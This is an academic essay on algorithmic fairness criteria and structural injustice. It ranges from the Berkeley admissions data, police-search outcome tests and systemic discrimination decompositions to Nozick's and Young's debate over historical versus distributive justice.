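Graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in the 1970s are the best-known case of a gap that changes when the figures are broken down. DePaul University's *Gender Bias in Berkeley Grad School Admissions* reports that Berkeley admitted 44% of the 8,442 men who applied and 35% of the 4,321 women. Peter Bickel, Eugene Hammel and William O'Connell analysed the figures in *Science* in 1975. They looked for the departments responsible and found very few that favoured men.

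The University of Pennsylvania's *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?* gives figures for the six largest departments, which received over a third of all applications.

| Department | Men applying | Women applying | Men admitted | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 825 | 108 | 62% | 82% |
| B | 560 | 25 | 63% | 68% |
| C | 325 | 593 | 37% | 34% |
| D | 417 | 375 | 33% | 35% |
| E | 191 | 393 | 28% | 24% |
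| F | 373 | 341 | 6% | 7% |
| All six | 2,691 | 1,835 | 45% | 30% |

Half of these men, but only 7% of the women, applied to departments A and B, which admitted most of their applicants. The University of Pennsylvania calculates that if men and women had applied to the six departments in the same proportions, with each department's admission rates unchanged, 39% of men and 43% of women would have got in.

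Bickel and colleagues thought the admissions committees were fair on the whole. They attributed the overall gap to earlier schooling and socialisation, which they believed had steered women towards more crowded and less well-funded fields. *Sex and Discipline Differences in Professional Socialization* (Sells, 1975) provides some evidence for this. In a sample of applicants to Berkeley for autumn 1972, 57% of the men and 8% of the women had taken a full course of school mathematics. These were not the applicants in the table, so the figures only suggest what might have kept women out of the mathematical departments.

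The admissions table would look the same whether women freely preferred English to engineering, schools discouraged girls from mathematics, or the university funded too few places in the subjects women chose. Whether to adjust for department depends on which of these happened. *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018) illustrates the danger of adjusting with the example of redlining, the practice of refusing loans in particular districts. If a lender refuses loans in Black neighbourhoods to avoid Black borrowers, an analyst who compares only applicants from the same neighbourhood will find no discrimination.

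Equal totals can hide a bias in the same way. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply to a university with two departments. The easier one admits 80% of men and 70% of women, and the harder one admits 30% of men and 20% of women. If 40 men and 60 women apply to the easier department and the rest apply to the harder one, 50 men and 50 women get in. The university satisfies demographic parity even though both departments favour men by ten percentage points.

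### Hit rates and double standards

The economist Gary Becker proposed judging decision-makers by the success of their decisions, an approach researchers call an outcome test. If the minority borrowers a bank approves repay more often than its white borrowers, the bank has probably held them to a higher standard. In policing, the equivalent figure is the hit rate, or precision, which is the share of searches that find contraband such as drugs or weapons. A lower hit rate for one group suggests that officers search its members on weaker evidence. A benchmark test instead compares the rates at which officers search each group.

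Suppose police can estimate each driver's chance of carrying contraband. They search drivers in group A whose chance is above 30% and drivers in group B whose chance is above 15%. In group A, some drivers have a 5% chance and the rest have a 50% chance. In group B, half have a 20% chance and half have an 80% chance.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Standard for a search | above 30% | above 15% |
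| Drivers whom police search | those at 50% | everyone |
| Hit rate | 50% | 50% |
| Hit rate if the standard were 30% for both | 50% | 80% |

The hit rates are equal, but group B faces the harsher standard. The police would not search its drivers who have a 20% chance of carrying contraband if those drivers belonged to group A. If the police treated the groups alike, the hit rates would differ, and someone relying on the outcome test would accuse them of being too quick to search group A.

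A hit rate is an average over everyone the police search, while the standard for searching concerns the people they only just decide to search. Statisticians call this the problem of infra-marginality. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) shows that comparing search rates as well as hit rates does not always solve it. In the paper's example, police search 71% of red drivers and 64% of blue drivers, with hit rates of 39% and 44%, so both tests suggest bias against red drivers. The tests would be right if police searched red drivers who were more than 30% likely to be guilty and blue drivers who were more than 35% likely. But the same figures could arise if the standards were 30% for red drivers and 25% for blue drivers, and guilty blue drivers were easier to tell from innocent ones. The bias would then be against blue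 drivers.

Simoiu and colleagues then tried to estimate the standards from 4.5 million traffic stops by the 100 largest local police departments in North Carolina.

| Driver | Search rate | Hit rate | Estimated standard for a search |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 32% | 15% |
| Black | 5.4% | 29% | 7% |
| Hispanic | 4.1% | 19% | 6% |
| Asian | 1.7% | 26% | 13% |

The state-wide hit rates for Black and white drivers are close, but the estimated standards differ by a factor of two. The two simpler tests conflicted for Black drivers in 42 of the 100 departments. In Raleigh, for example, police searched 4% of Black drivers and 2% of white drivers. They found contraband on 16% of the Black drivers they searched and 13% of the white drivers. The outcome test therefore indicates bias against white drivers. Simoiu and colleagues estimated standards of 6% for Black drivers and 9% for white drivers,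 which indicates bias against Black drivers. They suggest that Black drivers may more often have had contraband in plain view, which would raise the hit rate without changing the standard.

These estimates required assumptions as well as data, because each group in each department has three unknowns (the standard, the average risk and how widely risk varies) but only two observed rates. The researchers assumed that the risks follow a particular family of curves and that the effects of race and department combine in the same way everywhere. In *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, Gaebler and Goel (2024) write that the earlier estimates, which Goel helped produce, are sensitive to the exact form of the model and that the data alone do not identify them.

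Gaebler and Goel worked out when agreement between the two simple tests can be trusted. They assume that, as estimated risk rises, the share of people at that risk who belong to a given group either only rises or only falls. One group is then riskier throughout the range. If the police apply a single standard, they will search the riskier group at least as often, with a hit rate at least as high. A group with a higher search rate and a lower hit rate must therefore face a lower standard.

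The assumption fails in the police example above, because the risks alternate between the groups: 5% in A, 20% in B, 50% in A, 80% in B. Gaebler and Goel found that the assumption held approximately in data on lending, law students, bail and police stops, although their risk estimates were rough. In the lending data, they could observe repayment only among people who had received loans. They then applied the test to 2.8 million stops by 56 Californian agencies and found widespread discrimination against Black and Hispanic people in searches.

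Given a defensible assumption, then, outcome figures can show a double standard in a particular decision, so it is wrong to say they show nothing about causes. But the finding concerns only what officers do after stopping someone. It does not explain why the groups' risks differ or why police stopped those drivers.

### What inequality and equality leave open

Complaints about inequality often rest on a single percentage, such as the share of senior managers who are women. In *Only X%*, the philosopher Janet Radcliffe Richards argues that a figure like this does not show discrimination. If two groups end up with unequal results, something must have differed between them beforehand, but the results do not show what it was. Selectors may have treated women worse. Women may also have had different circumstances, such as small children at home, or different interests.

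Radcliffe Richards defines discrimination as a disadvantage that even the principles of the people imposing it cannot justify. She compares it to a race in which women have to run with balls and chains on their ankles. She thinks people who want employers to make room for parents are objecting to the kind of race being held, which she treats as a separate and much more disputed matter. Young would object to this division. Who looks after children, and whether good jobs assume that someone else does, are central to Young's idea of structure, so a gap could be structurally unjust without being discriminatory in Radcliffe Richards's sense.

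Her most contested step is to reject the presumption that, unless someone shows otherwise, women and men are alike on average in abilities and interests. She thinks the evidence of differences is growing, but does not go through it. Her argument requires only that nobody has ruled such differences out, and the same uncertainty would stop an employer from citing them to explain a gap. She also allows that comparisons can support suspicion. If women do as well as men at universities that take special care to treat them equally, but much worse at others, those other universities have a gap to explain. How far a gap should shift the burden of proof is a question for the defence of outcome criteria.

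Radcliffe Richards discusses unequal results, but her reasoning also applies to equal ones. If a woman dragging a ball and chain ties with a man in a race, she would be faster than him without it. Similarly, if women and men become senior managers in equal numbers, it may be that nobody held the women back, or the women may have been stronger candidates whom selectors held back by about the same amount. Unless we assume that the sexes are alike, we have no reason to expect fair treatment to produce equal results, so we can't treat equal results as a sign of fair treatment.

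Herington (2020), in *Measuring Fairness in an Unfair World*, argues that all three families of common criteria (independence, separation and sufficiency) rely on idealised assumptions about the causes at work, and that these assumptions fail where the model leaves out historical injustice or continuing oppression.

In the lending example, equal true positive rates compare only people who would repay. A woman who cannot repay because landlords kept her parents out of a better district is not in that comparison, so refusing her does not count as an error. Equal precision also takes each borrower's ability to repay as given. Demographic parity does not use repayment, but it counts a loan as the same benefit for everyone, even if estate agents steer one group towards houses that will lose value.

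The formula contains no assumption about history, so one could argue that the mistake lies with anyone who takes a passed test as proof of fairness. Even on that view, somebody has to study the background separately before drawing a conclusion about fairness from the figures.

### Splitting a gap into direct and systemic parts

Economists have traditionally looked for direct discrimination, where a decision-maker treats two people with the same record differently because of their group. Bohren, Hull and Imas (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination*, use the American case *Griggs v. Duke Power* to show what this approach misses. The company required a high school diploma for certain transfers, and Black and white employees with the same education had the same chance of moving. But discrimination in schooling had left fewer Black employees with diplomas, and the Supreme Court noted that the diploma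 was unrelated to whether someone could do the jobs. Transfer rates would therefore show no racial gap among employees with the same education, but a large one among employees equally able to do the work. A researcher has to decide what "equally qualified" means before measuring discrimination.

Their method splits the total gap in two. Write *M*(*g*, *s*) for the average treatment of people whom employers take to belong to group *g* and whose records are typical of group *s*. For white (*w*) and Black (*b*) applicants with the same underlying qualification,

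*M*(*w*, *w*) − *M*(*b*, *b*) = [*M*(*w*, *w*) − *M*(*b*, *w*)] + [*M*(*b*, *w*) − *M*(*b*, *b*)].

The first bracket is direct discrimination, because only the perceived group changes, and the second is systemic discrimination, because only the records change. *Treatment effects without multicollinearity?* (2024) applies the formula to earnings and estimates a total gap of $3,740 a year for Black workers, of which $2,230 is direct. The remaining $1,510 would be systemic. These figures come from observational data, not an experiment, so they depend on the statistical model.

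For a 2024 version of their paper, Bohren and colleagues sent fictitious applications to American automotive firms, varying the applicant's name and whether the applicant had held a similar job. Among applicants with no experience, the callback rate was 13 percentage points (90%) higher for those with distinctively white names than for those with distinctively Black names. Experience raised the callback rate by 10 points overall, and the racial gap among experienced applicants was only 4 points. To find out how the gap among inexperienced applicants affects later hiring, they also counted local job openings and asked hiring managers how often callbacks led to jobs. They concluded that systemic discrimination made up about half of total discrimination in the second round of hiring.

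The number of openings matters because applicants can try more than once. The figures imply first-round callback rates of about 27% for white applicants and 14% for Black applicants. If every callback led to a job and each application were independent, the same shares would gain experience in a town with one opening. With four openings, the shares would be 72% and 45%, a gap twice as wide. With twenty, nearly everyone would get a job, and the gap would shrink to 5 points. Bohren and colleagues likewise found that systemic discrimination was lower where openings were very scarce or very plentiful.

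However, there is more than one correct way to split the gap. Suppose that in the town with four openings, later callback rates are 27% for white and 14% for Black applicants without experience, and 33% and 29% for those with it. (The numbers are illustrative, though close to the experiment's.) The total gap is 10.6 points. If white applicants' records are the standard, as in the formula, 6.5 points are direct and 4.1 systemic. If Black applicants' records are the standard, 9.0 are direct and 1.6 systemic. The results differ because employers discriminate more against Black applicants without experience than against those with it, so the split depends on whose experience is held fixed.

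A second experiment examined recommendation letters in science and technology hiring, according to the 2025 abstract by Bohren and colleagues. The researchers used a language model to write letters for identical CVs with male and female names, and the wording differed by sex, as other researchers had found in letters by people. Hiring managers who rated the applications assigned men with letters written for men a 21% higher wage than women with letters written for women. When women had the men's letters, the gaps in wages and hiring became statistically insignificant, so almost all of the discrimination came through the letters. Letters by real referees might have larger or smaller effects.

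In one laboratory experiment in the earlier version, participants worked for two companies, one of which paid members of one group less for the same effort. Those who expected the lower pay made less effort, and so earned less from the second company too, although it treated everyone alike. An auditor who saw only the second company's records would have seen one group make less effort and earn less, and could easily have attributed the difference to preference.

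Researchers who use this method must also choose which earlier decisions to include. A researcher who counts only discrimination in referees' letters will find a different systemic share of the same gap than one who counts discrimination in schooling. In both cases, the systemic part must originate in direct discrimination. Bohren and colleagues put differences that arise in other ways in a separate category, which covers much of what Young describes. No landlord or employer in Sandy's story treats her worse because of her group, so even a perfect measurement of systemic discrimination would leave out her situation.

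### Causal criteria and the objection to them

Some computer scientists have built causes into the criteria themselves. Matt Kusner and colleagues proposed counterfactual fairness in 2017. A decision satisfies it if the same person would have had the same chance of a favourable decision as a member of another group, after allowing for everything that belonging to the other group would have changed. In symbols, with *X* for what the lender knows about the applicant,

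P(*D*(*a*) = 1 | *X* = *x*, *A* = *a*) = P(*D*(*a*′) = 1 | *X* = *x*, *A* = *a*),

where *D*(*a*′) is the decision the person would have received as a member of group *a*′. The condition after the bar is the same on both sides, because both concern the same actual applicant.

This standard is demanding because a lender who relies on wealth fails it if belonging to a different group would have changed an applicant's wealth. Both lenders at the start of this section also fail it if group membership is a cause of the differences in their data. Razieh Nabi and Ilya Shpitser in 2018, and Silvia Chiappa in 2019, developed a less sweeping approach, usually called path-specific fairness. An analyst draws a diagram of how group membership affects the decision, marks some paths as unfair, and requires the effect along those paths to be zero.

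At Berkeley, one route runs from an applicant's sex directly to the committee's decision, and another runs through the choice of department. The university looks fair if only the direct route counts as unfair, but it has a nine-point gap to explain if the route through departments does too. A more detailed diagram might include school mathematics, so that only the part of the second route that runs through it counts as unfair. To use this method, people have to state which influences they object to, which they didn't have to do when comparing overall admission rates. But the moral judgement about the routes has to come from outside the method, as does most of the diagram, since several diagrams can often fit the same data.

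Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann raise a deeper objection in *What's Sex Got to Do with Fair Machine Learning?* (2020). A causal diagram treats sex as separate from its supposed effects, such as choice of department, so that one could in principle change a link between them without changing what sex is. They think this misunderstands sex as a social category. In their view, expectations about which subjects suit women, who looks after children and how others treat a woman at work are part of what makes being a woman a social position, rather than consequences of some separate trait. If they are right, asking how a committee would have treated the same woman as a man, with everything else about her unchanged, is not a well-formed question, because little of the social category would remain without those features.

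James Greiner and Donald Rubin argued in 2011 that experiments need not change anybody's race or sex, because researchers can study the effect of *perceived* race or sex, which a name on an application can alter. This works well for the direct part of Bohren and colleagues' split. If an employer calls back one CV and ignores another that differs only in the name, the employer has responded to the name, and a court or a manager can act on that without a theory of race. But the name may not change perceived race alone, because names also suggest social class and upbringing. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann could say that these associations are part of what race means to the employer, so removing them would not isolate the effect of race any better.

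Maya Sen and Omar Wasow offered a different reply in 2016. They describe race as a "bundle of sticks" that includes neighbourhood, dialect, skin colour and social status, and suggest studying the parts that can change. They accept much of the objection, but researchers can still ask what happens if a family moves, a school offers more mathematics or a referee writes a different letter, without asking what would happen if someone belonged to another race.

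The systemic part is harder to measure in full. Researchers can give a woman a letter written for a man and measure the effect of that specific change. But giving her the whole record she would have had as a man means imagining a different childhood, and they have no experiment for that. They can add up the effects of particular changes, but the total depends on which changes they think to include.

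## Is justice about who has what, or how it came about?

Knowing what caused a gap between groups helps in deciding how to close it, but philosophers disagree about whether the cause also affects how unjust the gap is. The American philosopher Robert Nozick, an opponent of redistribution, made one of the best-known arguments that it does. His *Distributive Justice* (1974), part of his book *Anarchy, State and Utopia*, contrasts historical principles, under which the justice of a distribution depends on how it came about, with end-state principles, under which it depends only on who has what.

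### Nozick's historical test

Nozick's own theory has three principles. The principle of acquisition covers how people may come to own unowned things. The principle of transfer allows gifts and voluntary exchange but not theft or fraud. The principle of rectification covers what people should do about past violations. A distribution is just if everyone is entitled, under these principles, to what they hold. Nozick compares a legitimate transfer, which preserves justice, to a valid step in a proof, which preserves truth. He notes that the comparison fails at one point, because a conclusion is true if someone *could* derive it from true premises, but a thief does not own what he stole just because his victims could have given it to him.

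The case against end-state principles can be put in four lines.

1. Two distributions can have the same profile but different histories. (If you have ten and I have five, swapping us leaves the profile unchanged.)
2. The history of a holding affects who is entitled to it.
3. An end-state principle ranks distributions with the same profile as equally just.
4. So end-state principles sometimes give the wrong verdict.

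The argument depends mostly on the second premise. Nozick supports it with the example of prisoners. Few people would judge how a society distributes freedom without asking what its prisoners had done. He also imagines a socialist who thinks workers should own what they produce. If capitalists held the shares that workers ought to have, and workers held the capitalists' shares, the profile would match the socialist's ideal, but the socialist would still object.

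Fairness criteria use more information than who receives what, but this does not make them historical in Nozick's sense. Demographic parity uses group labels, and equal true positive rates also use whether each person would repay. Nozick's example is the principle "distribute according to I.Q.", which needs information beyond the distribution but is not historical, because it gives nobody a claim based on past actions. Equal true positive rates use repayment in much the same way as this principle uses intelligence. Tracking outcomes over time does not make a criterion historical either, since Nozick also counts as end-state a principle that gives people more now to make up for having had less earlier. A regulator could compare selection rates every year for thirty years and still have no record of who had cheated whom.

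This argument shows that profiles alone do not determine whether a distribution is just, but it leaves open that they matter. To rule out patterns altogether, Nozick asks readers to start from whatever distribution they think just. A million people then each pay 25 cents to watch the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain, who ends the season with $250,000, more than anyone else has. The spectators were entitled to their money and gave it willingly, and everyone else has what they had before. Nozick asks why the second distribution isn't just if the first one was. He concludes that nobody can maintain a pattern without continually interfering in people's lives.

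Nozick's Chamberlain example relies on two assumptions that can be disputed. The first is that the original shares came with an unlimited right to transfer them. They could have been taxable from the start, and a quarter would still buy most of a ticket after tax. The second is that the exchange doesn't affect third parties. They have as many dollars as before, but if several thousand people with Chamberlain's income move to a city with a fixed number of flats, a shop assistant's wages will cover less of her rent. Any complaint she has is about the combined effect of many legitimate transfers, and Nozick's theory doesn't allow for complaints of that kind.

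### Young against the distributive paradigm

In *Justice and the Politics of Difference* (1990), Young criticises what she calls the distributive paradigm, which equates social justice with the proper distribution of benefits and burdens. She argues that theorists who think this way focus on income, wealth and jobs, and take for granted the institutions that determine who gets them. They can also include power, opportunity and self-respect, but then they treat relations and processes as if they were things that can be distributed.

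Young's examples are mostly local disputes. A major employer in an Ohio city announces, without warning or consultation, that it will close its plant, putting half the city out of work. Residents snicker at talk of compensation because they object to a private company having the right to make that decision at all. A rural town in Massachusetts protests that state law doesn't let it refuse a hazardous waste plant. Clerical workers' organisations say nobody should have to spend the whole working day typing meaningless numbers at monitored speed, and Young thinks they would say the same if the job paid $30,000 a year.

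Young argues that justice covers more than distribution, because rules about who decides, the division of labour and the way a culture portrays a group can all be unjust, yet none of these is a good that anyone distributes. Few people would deny that they can be unjust. The controversial claim is that they are not distributed goods, and the distributive replies below are aimed at it. Young holds that getting basic goods to people in severe need must come first, but she objects to stopping there and proposes domination and oppression as the starting point for thinking about justice.

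### Where Nozick and Young part

Nozick's and Young's criticisms overlap. Nozick complains that patterned theories are about recipients and leave out the people who make and give things. Young complains that they treat people mainly as possessors and consumers, and leave out what people do and decide. Both use the term "end-state" for what they reject.

Nozick and Young have very different politics. Nozick thinks taxing earnings is "on a par with forced labor", while Young suggests that justice may require giving the Ohio workers the option to take over the plant.

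Nozick and Young disagree because Nozick judges each step of a process separately, and holds that if no step is unjust, the result can't be either, while Young looks at what the steps produce together. In her story of Sandy, a tenant facing homelessness, a developer buys a building and landlords ask for deposits, but nobody steals or lies. If they were all entitled to what they held, Nozick's theory implies that Sandy has no complaint of justice. Young considers her situation a standard case of injustice. "It matters how the outcome came about" can therefore mean two different things, and a critic of outcome-based criteria who cites both philosophers in support has to decide which claim to defend.

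Under Nozick's theory, an actual distribution is just only if its history is free of wrongs or those wrongs have been rectified. It is hard to believe that either is true of American housing. Nozick lists enslavement, fraud and forcible exclusion from markets among the wrongs that call for rectification. He asks how far back people must go in correcting them and what the descendants of those who benefited owe, and says he knows of no sophisticated treatment of these questions.

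Later in *Anarchy, State and Utopia*, Nozick considers what a society without good records of past injustice might do. Suppose victims of injustice generally end up worse off than they would have been, and the worst-off group is the most likely to contain victims of the most serious wrongs, or their descendants. A rough rule of thumb might then be to organise society so that the worst-off group does as well as possible. Nozick offers this only as an example, but it closely resembles John Rawls's difference principle. So even a theory that rejects patterns can allow one as a substitute for missing history.

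*Present Payments, Past Wrongs*, an essay in the journal *Libertarian Papers*, disputes that rectification could justify wholesale redistribution. It argues that thieves cover their tracks, so people buy stolen property with no reason to suspect it, and that the duty to repair old wrongs is not comparable to the original duty to respect property. Buyers' innocence is a good reason not to seize a particular family's house. It is less persuasive when a government took part in the original wrong, because the government cannot claim to have bought in good faith, although innocent taxpayers would still bear the cost.

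### Changing who fills a structure

Lawyers face a practical version of Young's problem when they decide what affirmative action is for. The legal scholar Sandra Fredman (2017), in *Reimagining power relations*, discusses South Africa, whose constitution treats such measures as part of equality and not as exceptions to it. She defends a "substantive" conception of equality with four dimensions:

- redressing socio-economic disadvantage;
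- countering stigma, stereotyping, humiliation and violence;
- enabling people to participate fully in society and make their voices heard;
- accommodating difference and changing structures, so that people need not conform to the dominant group's norm as the price of equality.

She does not rank the four, and they can conflict. A hiring preference, for example, may reduce poverty but lead colleagues to regard those hired as unqualified. In such cases, she would look for a compromise before sacrificing one to another.

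A workforce target is a form of demographic parity, and measures only a little of this. South African employment plans have used population statistics with the aim of making each workforce reflect the country. Fredman reports that after two court cases, *Barnard* and *Correctional Services*, the resulting shares also operate as ceilings, even for groups that apartheid disadvantaged. To use invented figures, if a group makes up 3% of the population and a department has 20 posts, the group's share is 0.6 of a post, so employing one member would exceed the target. Fredman names South African Indians as a group that could reach its ceiling with one representative or fewer.

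Gains can also be uneven within a group. Affirmative action often provides access to a small number of elite positions, which the group's better-off members are best placed to take. India therefore excludes what its courts call the "creamy layer", the members of an eligible group who earn above a set maximum. Comparing groups' average success would not show whether the exclusion was necessary.

Fredman's most important point for outcome-based criteria is that affirmative action may change the racial or gender composition of a structure without changing the structure itself. For example, a law firm might expect its partners to work seventy hours a week and promote equal numbers of women and men, choosing women who have no children or can afford full-time nannies. The firm would have parity among its partners, but a parent who does the childcare at home would still have no chance of becoming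 one. The philosopher Nancy Fraser, in *A Rejoinder to Iris Young*, draws a related distinction between affirmative and transformative currents in movements against sexism and racism. Affirmative remedies adjust the results of a social arrangement, while transformative ones change the arrangement itself. Unlike Young, she treats distribution as one of two paradigms of justice, alongside recognition, and argues that a single political programme can combine them.

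The argument shows that composition and structure are different, so evidence about one is not evidence about the other. But one may still affect the other. The new partners might cut the firm's hours once they had votes, and we can only learn whether people in that position usually do so by studying quotas in practice.

### A fair loan and an unaffordable city

Kasirzadeh applies the argument to lending with the example of Mandy, a tenant who gets a "fair" loan from the technology company that is driving up her city's rents. The loan does not change the company's power over the housing market, so even a criterion that favoured people like Mandy would not solve the problem.

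That much seems right. Kasirzadeh goes further and concludes that distributive solutions are "inherently incapable" of stopping long cycles of inequality because they concern outcomes. This does not follow from one case. A loan programme big enough for tenants to buy their buildings together would distribute money and also change who sets the rents. Whether a distribution changes the structure depends on its size, its terms and what people do with it.

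One could also blame the company, rather than the criterion, for claiming that passing a lending test amounts to social justice. Kasirzadeh could accept this, since part of the worry is that companies use small technical corrections for "ethics washing". But the objection would then be to the claims people make for the criterion rather than to the criterion itself.

Kasirzadeh adopts Young's view that everyone who takes part in a process that produces injustice shares a responsibility to change it, whether or not they are to blame. How much each person should do depends on their power, privilege, interest in change and ability to act with others. In Mandy's city, the company has the most power and its well-paid staff are privileged. The tenants have the strongest interest in lower rents, and a tenants' movement or a union could organise them.

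There is a tension in Kasirzadeh's account, which describes the injustice as the sum of arguably blameless actions but also names the company as its key cause. In a typology summarised by Browne and McKeown, Maeve McKeown calls structural injustice "pure" if nobody could foresee or remedy it, "avoidable" if powerful agents could but fail to, and "deliberate" if they perpetuate it for their own benefit. If the company could build homes for its staff and knows what their arrival does to rents, Mandy's case is at least avoidable. Ordinary blame would then apply as well as shared responsibility, and an audit of the company's conduct might find more than an audit of its loans.

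### Measuring the distance to an ideal

Fazelpour and Lipton (2020), in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, locate the problem in a way of thinking they call ideal theorising. Researchers imagine a fair world, write a formula for how far the actual one departs from it, and adjust a model to reduce the distance. For demographic parity the distance might be

|P(*D* = 1 | *A* = *a*) − P(*D* = 1 | *A* = *b*)|,

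the difference between two selection rates. But shortening the distance to an ideal and improving the actual situation are different tasks. Healthy people walk without crutches, yet taking the crutches from someone with a broken leg does not bring that person closer to health. The political example in the paper is the argument that because a just society would ignore race, governments should end policies that take account of it now.

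Some of the resulting mistakes arise because the formula leaves out what each person is due. A judge who refuses parole to every defendant, whatever the facts, treats all groups equally but still wrongs many of the defendants, regardless of how anyone else was treated. Other mistakes arise because the formula gives the same value whichever group is behind. In American higher education, white students are under-represented compared with East Asian students, and Black students compared with white students. Fazelpour and Lipton point out that the East Asian lead arose despite a history of discrimination, while the Black shortfall arose because of one. A naive use of demographic parity would require the same correction in both cases, so Nozick's complaint about identical profiles also applies to admissions.

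Their most instructive case comes from a 2018 study by Lipton and two colleagues, which used admissions data from a graduate programme in computer science. The researchers examined methods that require a model to select women and men at equal rates without using anyone's sex. Such a model needs substitutes for sex, and one it used was the applicant's subfield. It raised the scores of people in subfields popular with women, such as human-computer interaction, and lowered them in those dominated by men, such as machine learning. The overall selection rates became equal, but women who wanted to enter the most male-dominated subfields were now at a disadvantage, and anyone who understood the system had a reason to steer women away from them.

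A defender could reply that each case calls for a better ideal, one that includes rights to due process, attention to history and parity within subfields. That would fix the examples, but an admissions officer would still not know which departure from the ideal to tackle first, and closing one gap can widen another, as the conflict between fairness criteria shows. Fazelpour and Lipton interpret the impossibility theorems as showing that a lender, which controls only its own decisions, cannot use those decisions alone to remove every disparity that an unjust society has produced.

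Fazelpour and Lipton recommend an alternative that follows the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson. People start with an actual complaint, look for the mechanisms behind it, and ask who is responsible for changing them. They treat ideals as hypotheses about what would help and revise the ones that fail. This seems a better procedure, but it still requires a standard for deciding whether a change has helped, and outcome figures will often be part of the evidence. Fazelpour and Lipton also call many fairness metrics useful diagnostics.

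### Which cases are alike?

In *Proceed with Caution*, Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach (2021) argue that structural injustice makes even a fair procedure, meaning one that applies the same rules to everybody, harder to achieve than it seems. They imagine a mortgage lender whose system predicts default accurately and treats applicants with equal credit risk equally. Three applications with the same credit risk come from a single mother who has gaps in her employment because there was no affordable childcare near her home or work, a couple in a formerly redlined district with underfunded schools and a polluting highway, and an applicant who has faced no such disadvantage. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach deny that these applications are alike, though the system treats them as if they were.

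Hiding race from the system would not help, because so many other facts correlate with it. Even a neighbourhood's temperature might help predict default, since redlined districts tend to have more pavement and fewer trees, which makes them hotter.

A formula that Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed in 2012 shows where the difficulty lies. Let *d*(*x*, *y*) measure how different two applicants are for the purpose at hand, from 0 to 1. For a yes-or-no decision, their condition for treating like cases alike becomes

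|P(*D* = 1 | *x*) − P(*D* = 1 | *y*)| ≤ *d*(*x*, *y*).

If *d* measures only credit risk, the distance between the single mother and the applicant without her disadvantages is 0, and they must have the same chance of a loan. If *d* also takes into account the reasons for the risk, the distance might be 0.3, and their chances may differ by up to 30 percentage points. The condition sets a maximum difference but no minimum, so a lender who ignored the mother's circumstances would still satisfy it. The mathematics doesn't determine *d*, so someone still has to answer the moral question of which differences matter.

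Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach conclude that a fair procedure must consider how injustice has shaped each case, and that people using a prediction must not treat it as settling what to do. If a loan officer is reasonably sure that injustice explains an applicant's risk, the applicant should get a more lenient rate. If the officer is unsure, the applicant should get the benefit of the doubt while the officer finds out more. Some may worry that so much caution would paralyse lending, but Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach reply that lenders can act while suspending belief. For example, a lender could approve more loans for disadvantaged groups now and revise the policy later.

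The argument depends on the purpose of the comparison. For predicting repayment, the single mother and the other applicant are alike. They differ in what they are owed, and it takes a further argument to show that the bank owes it. If the bank charges her less than her risk warrants, its shareholders or other borrowers pay for the childcare that her town did not provide. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach answer that private companies help to shape social structures, and that lenders have a particular history of racial discrimination. That is a fair reason for some lenders to bear some of the cost, but it does not obviously extend to a lender that opened last year.

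In Kasirzadeh's story, Mandy gets the maximum loan, and it probably ruins her. If structural injustice has actually raised someone's risk of default, approving the loan as an act of justice may leave her with a debt she can't pay. A lower rate would reduce the danger, and Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach want officers to consider other responses too, including social services. But a loan officer who can offer only loans may have no just option.

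### The distributive replies

A defender of distribution can question Young's claim that power and opportunity are not goods that anyone distributes. In the Ohio case, the company holds all the power to decide whether the plant closes and the residents hold none, which is an extremely unequal distribution. Likewise, the typists have less interesting work than their managers, and unfair portrayals on television give some groups less respect than others. On this view, we assess a structure by the opportunities and power it gives people in different positions, and it is unjust when it gives some of them too little. Even in the passage Young uses as her chapter's epigraph, Marx traces the distribution of consumer goods to "the distribution of the conditions of production".

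Young anticipates the reply and answers that talk of distributing power misrepresents it as a static thing. This is weak as a claim about logic. Income is also a product of relations between people, and economists describe its distribution without treating it as static. A doctor can describe the distribution of blood pressure in a town although nobody handed it out. Young's claim is stronger if it is about habits of thought, and Young often says only that the paradigm "tends" to mislead. Someone who thinks of the Ohio dispute as a shortage of power will look for power to transfer. But the residents want a new rule, such as a duty to consult the town or a right for workers to buy the plant, and there is no power to transfer until someone makes that rule.

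So the reply explains what is wrong in Young's examples, but it is less useful for understanding why the wrong persists or how to end it. It also does little to defend the usual fairness criteria, because many decisions that meet them would be unjust under a distributive theory rich enough to answer Young.

Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2024) give a more technical reply in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* They think both critics and defenders have misunderstood what group criteria are for. Theories of distributive justice typically specify what individuals should get. Egalitarians want equal shares. Sufficientarians want everyone to have enough, and an example from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt shows why that can matter more. If ten people each need five units of medicine to survive and there are only forty units, all ten would die if they got equal shares of four. "Maximin"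 theories want the worst-off to have as much as possible. No real system achieves any of these patterns exactly, so some people will get less than they should. On this account, group criteria test whether such shortfalls fall more heavily on one group.

Six workers with equal talent and motivation, three from group A and three from group B, earn €10, €20, €30, €40, €50 and €60 an hour. If the groups alternate from the lowest wage to the highest, starting with A, then A averages €30 and B averages €40. If B's members hold the three lowest wages, B averages €20 and A averages €50. Both distributions contain the same six wages, so maximin ranks them equally, but Hertweck and colleagues regard the second as a sign of structural injustice, assuming the differences are too large to be due to chance. Conversely, a bank clerk who decides every loan by tossing a coin passes the group test but makes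 the wrong decision for many people. One therefore needs to check both the overall pattern and how departures from it are spread across the groups.

Their central claim is that if every individual received exactly what the right theory requires, there would be no shortfalls to distribute unfairly between groups, and so no structural injustice in how those requirements were met.

This argument is valid, and nearly true by definition. It explains why group comparisons are worth making and why they cannot by themselves establish that a system is just. It would not succeed as an answer to Young, but Hertweck and colleagues do not offer it as one. They explain in a footnote that they use "structural injustice" in a different sense from Young, that they strongly agree with Kasirzadeh about the limits of the criteria, and that nobody should take a passed test as proof of fairness.

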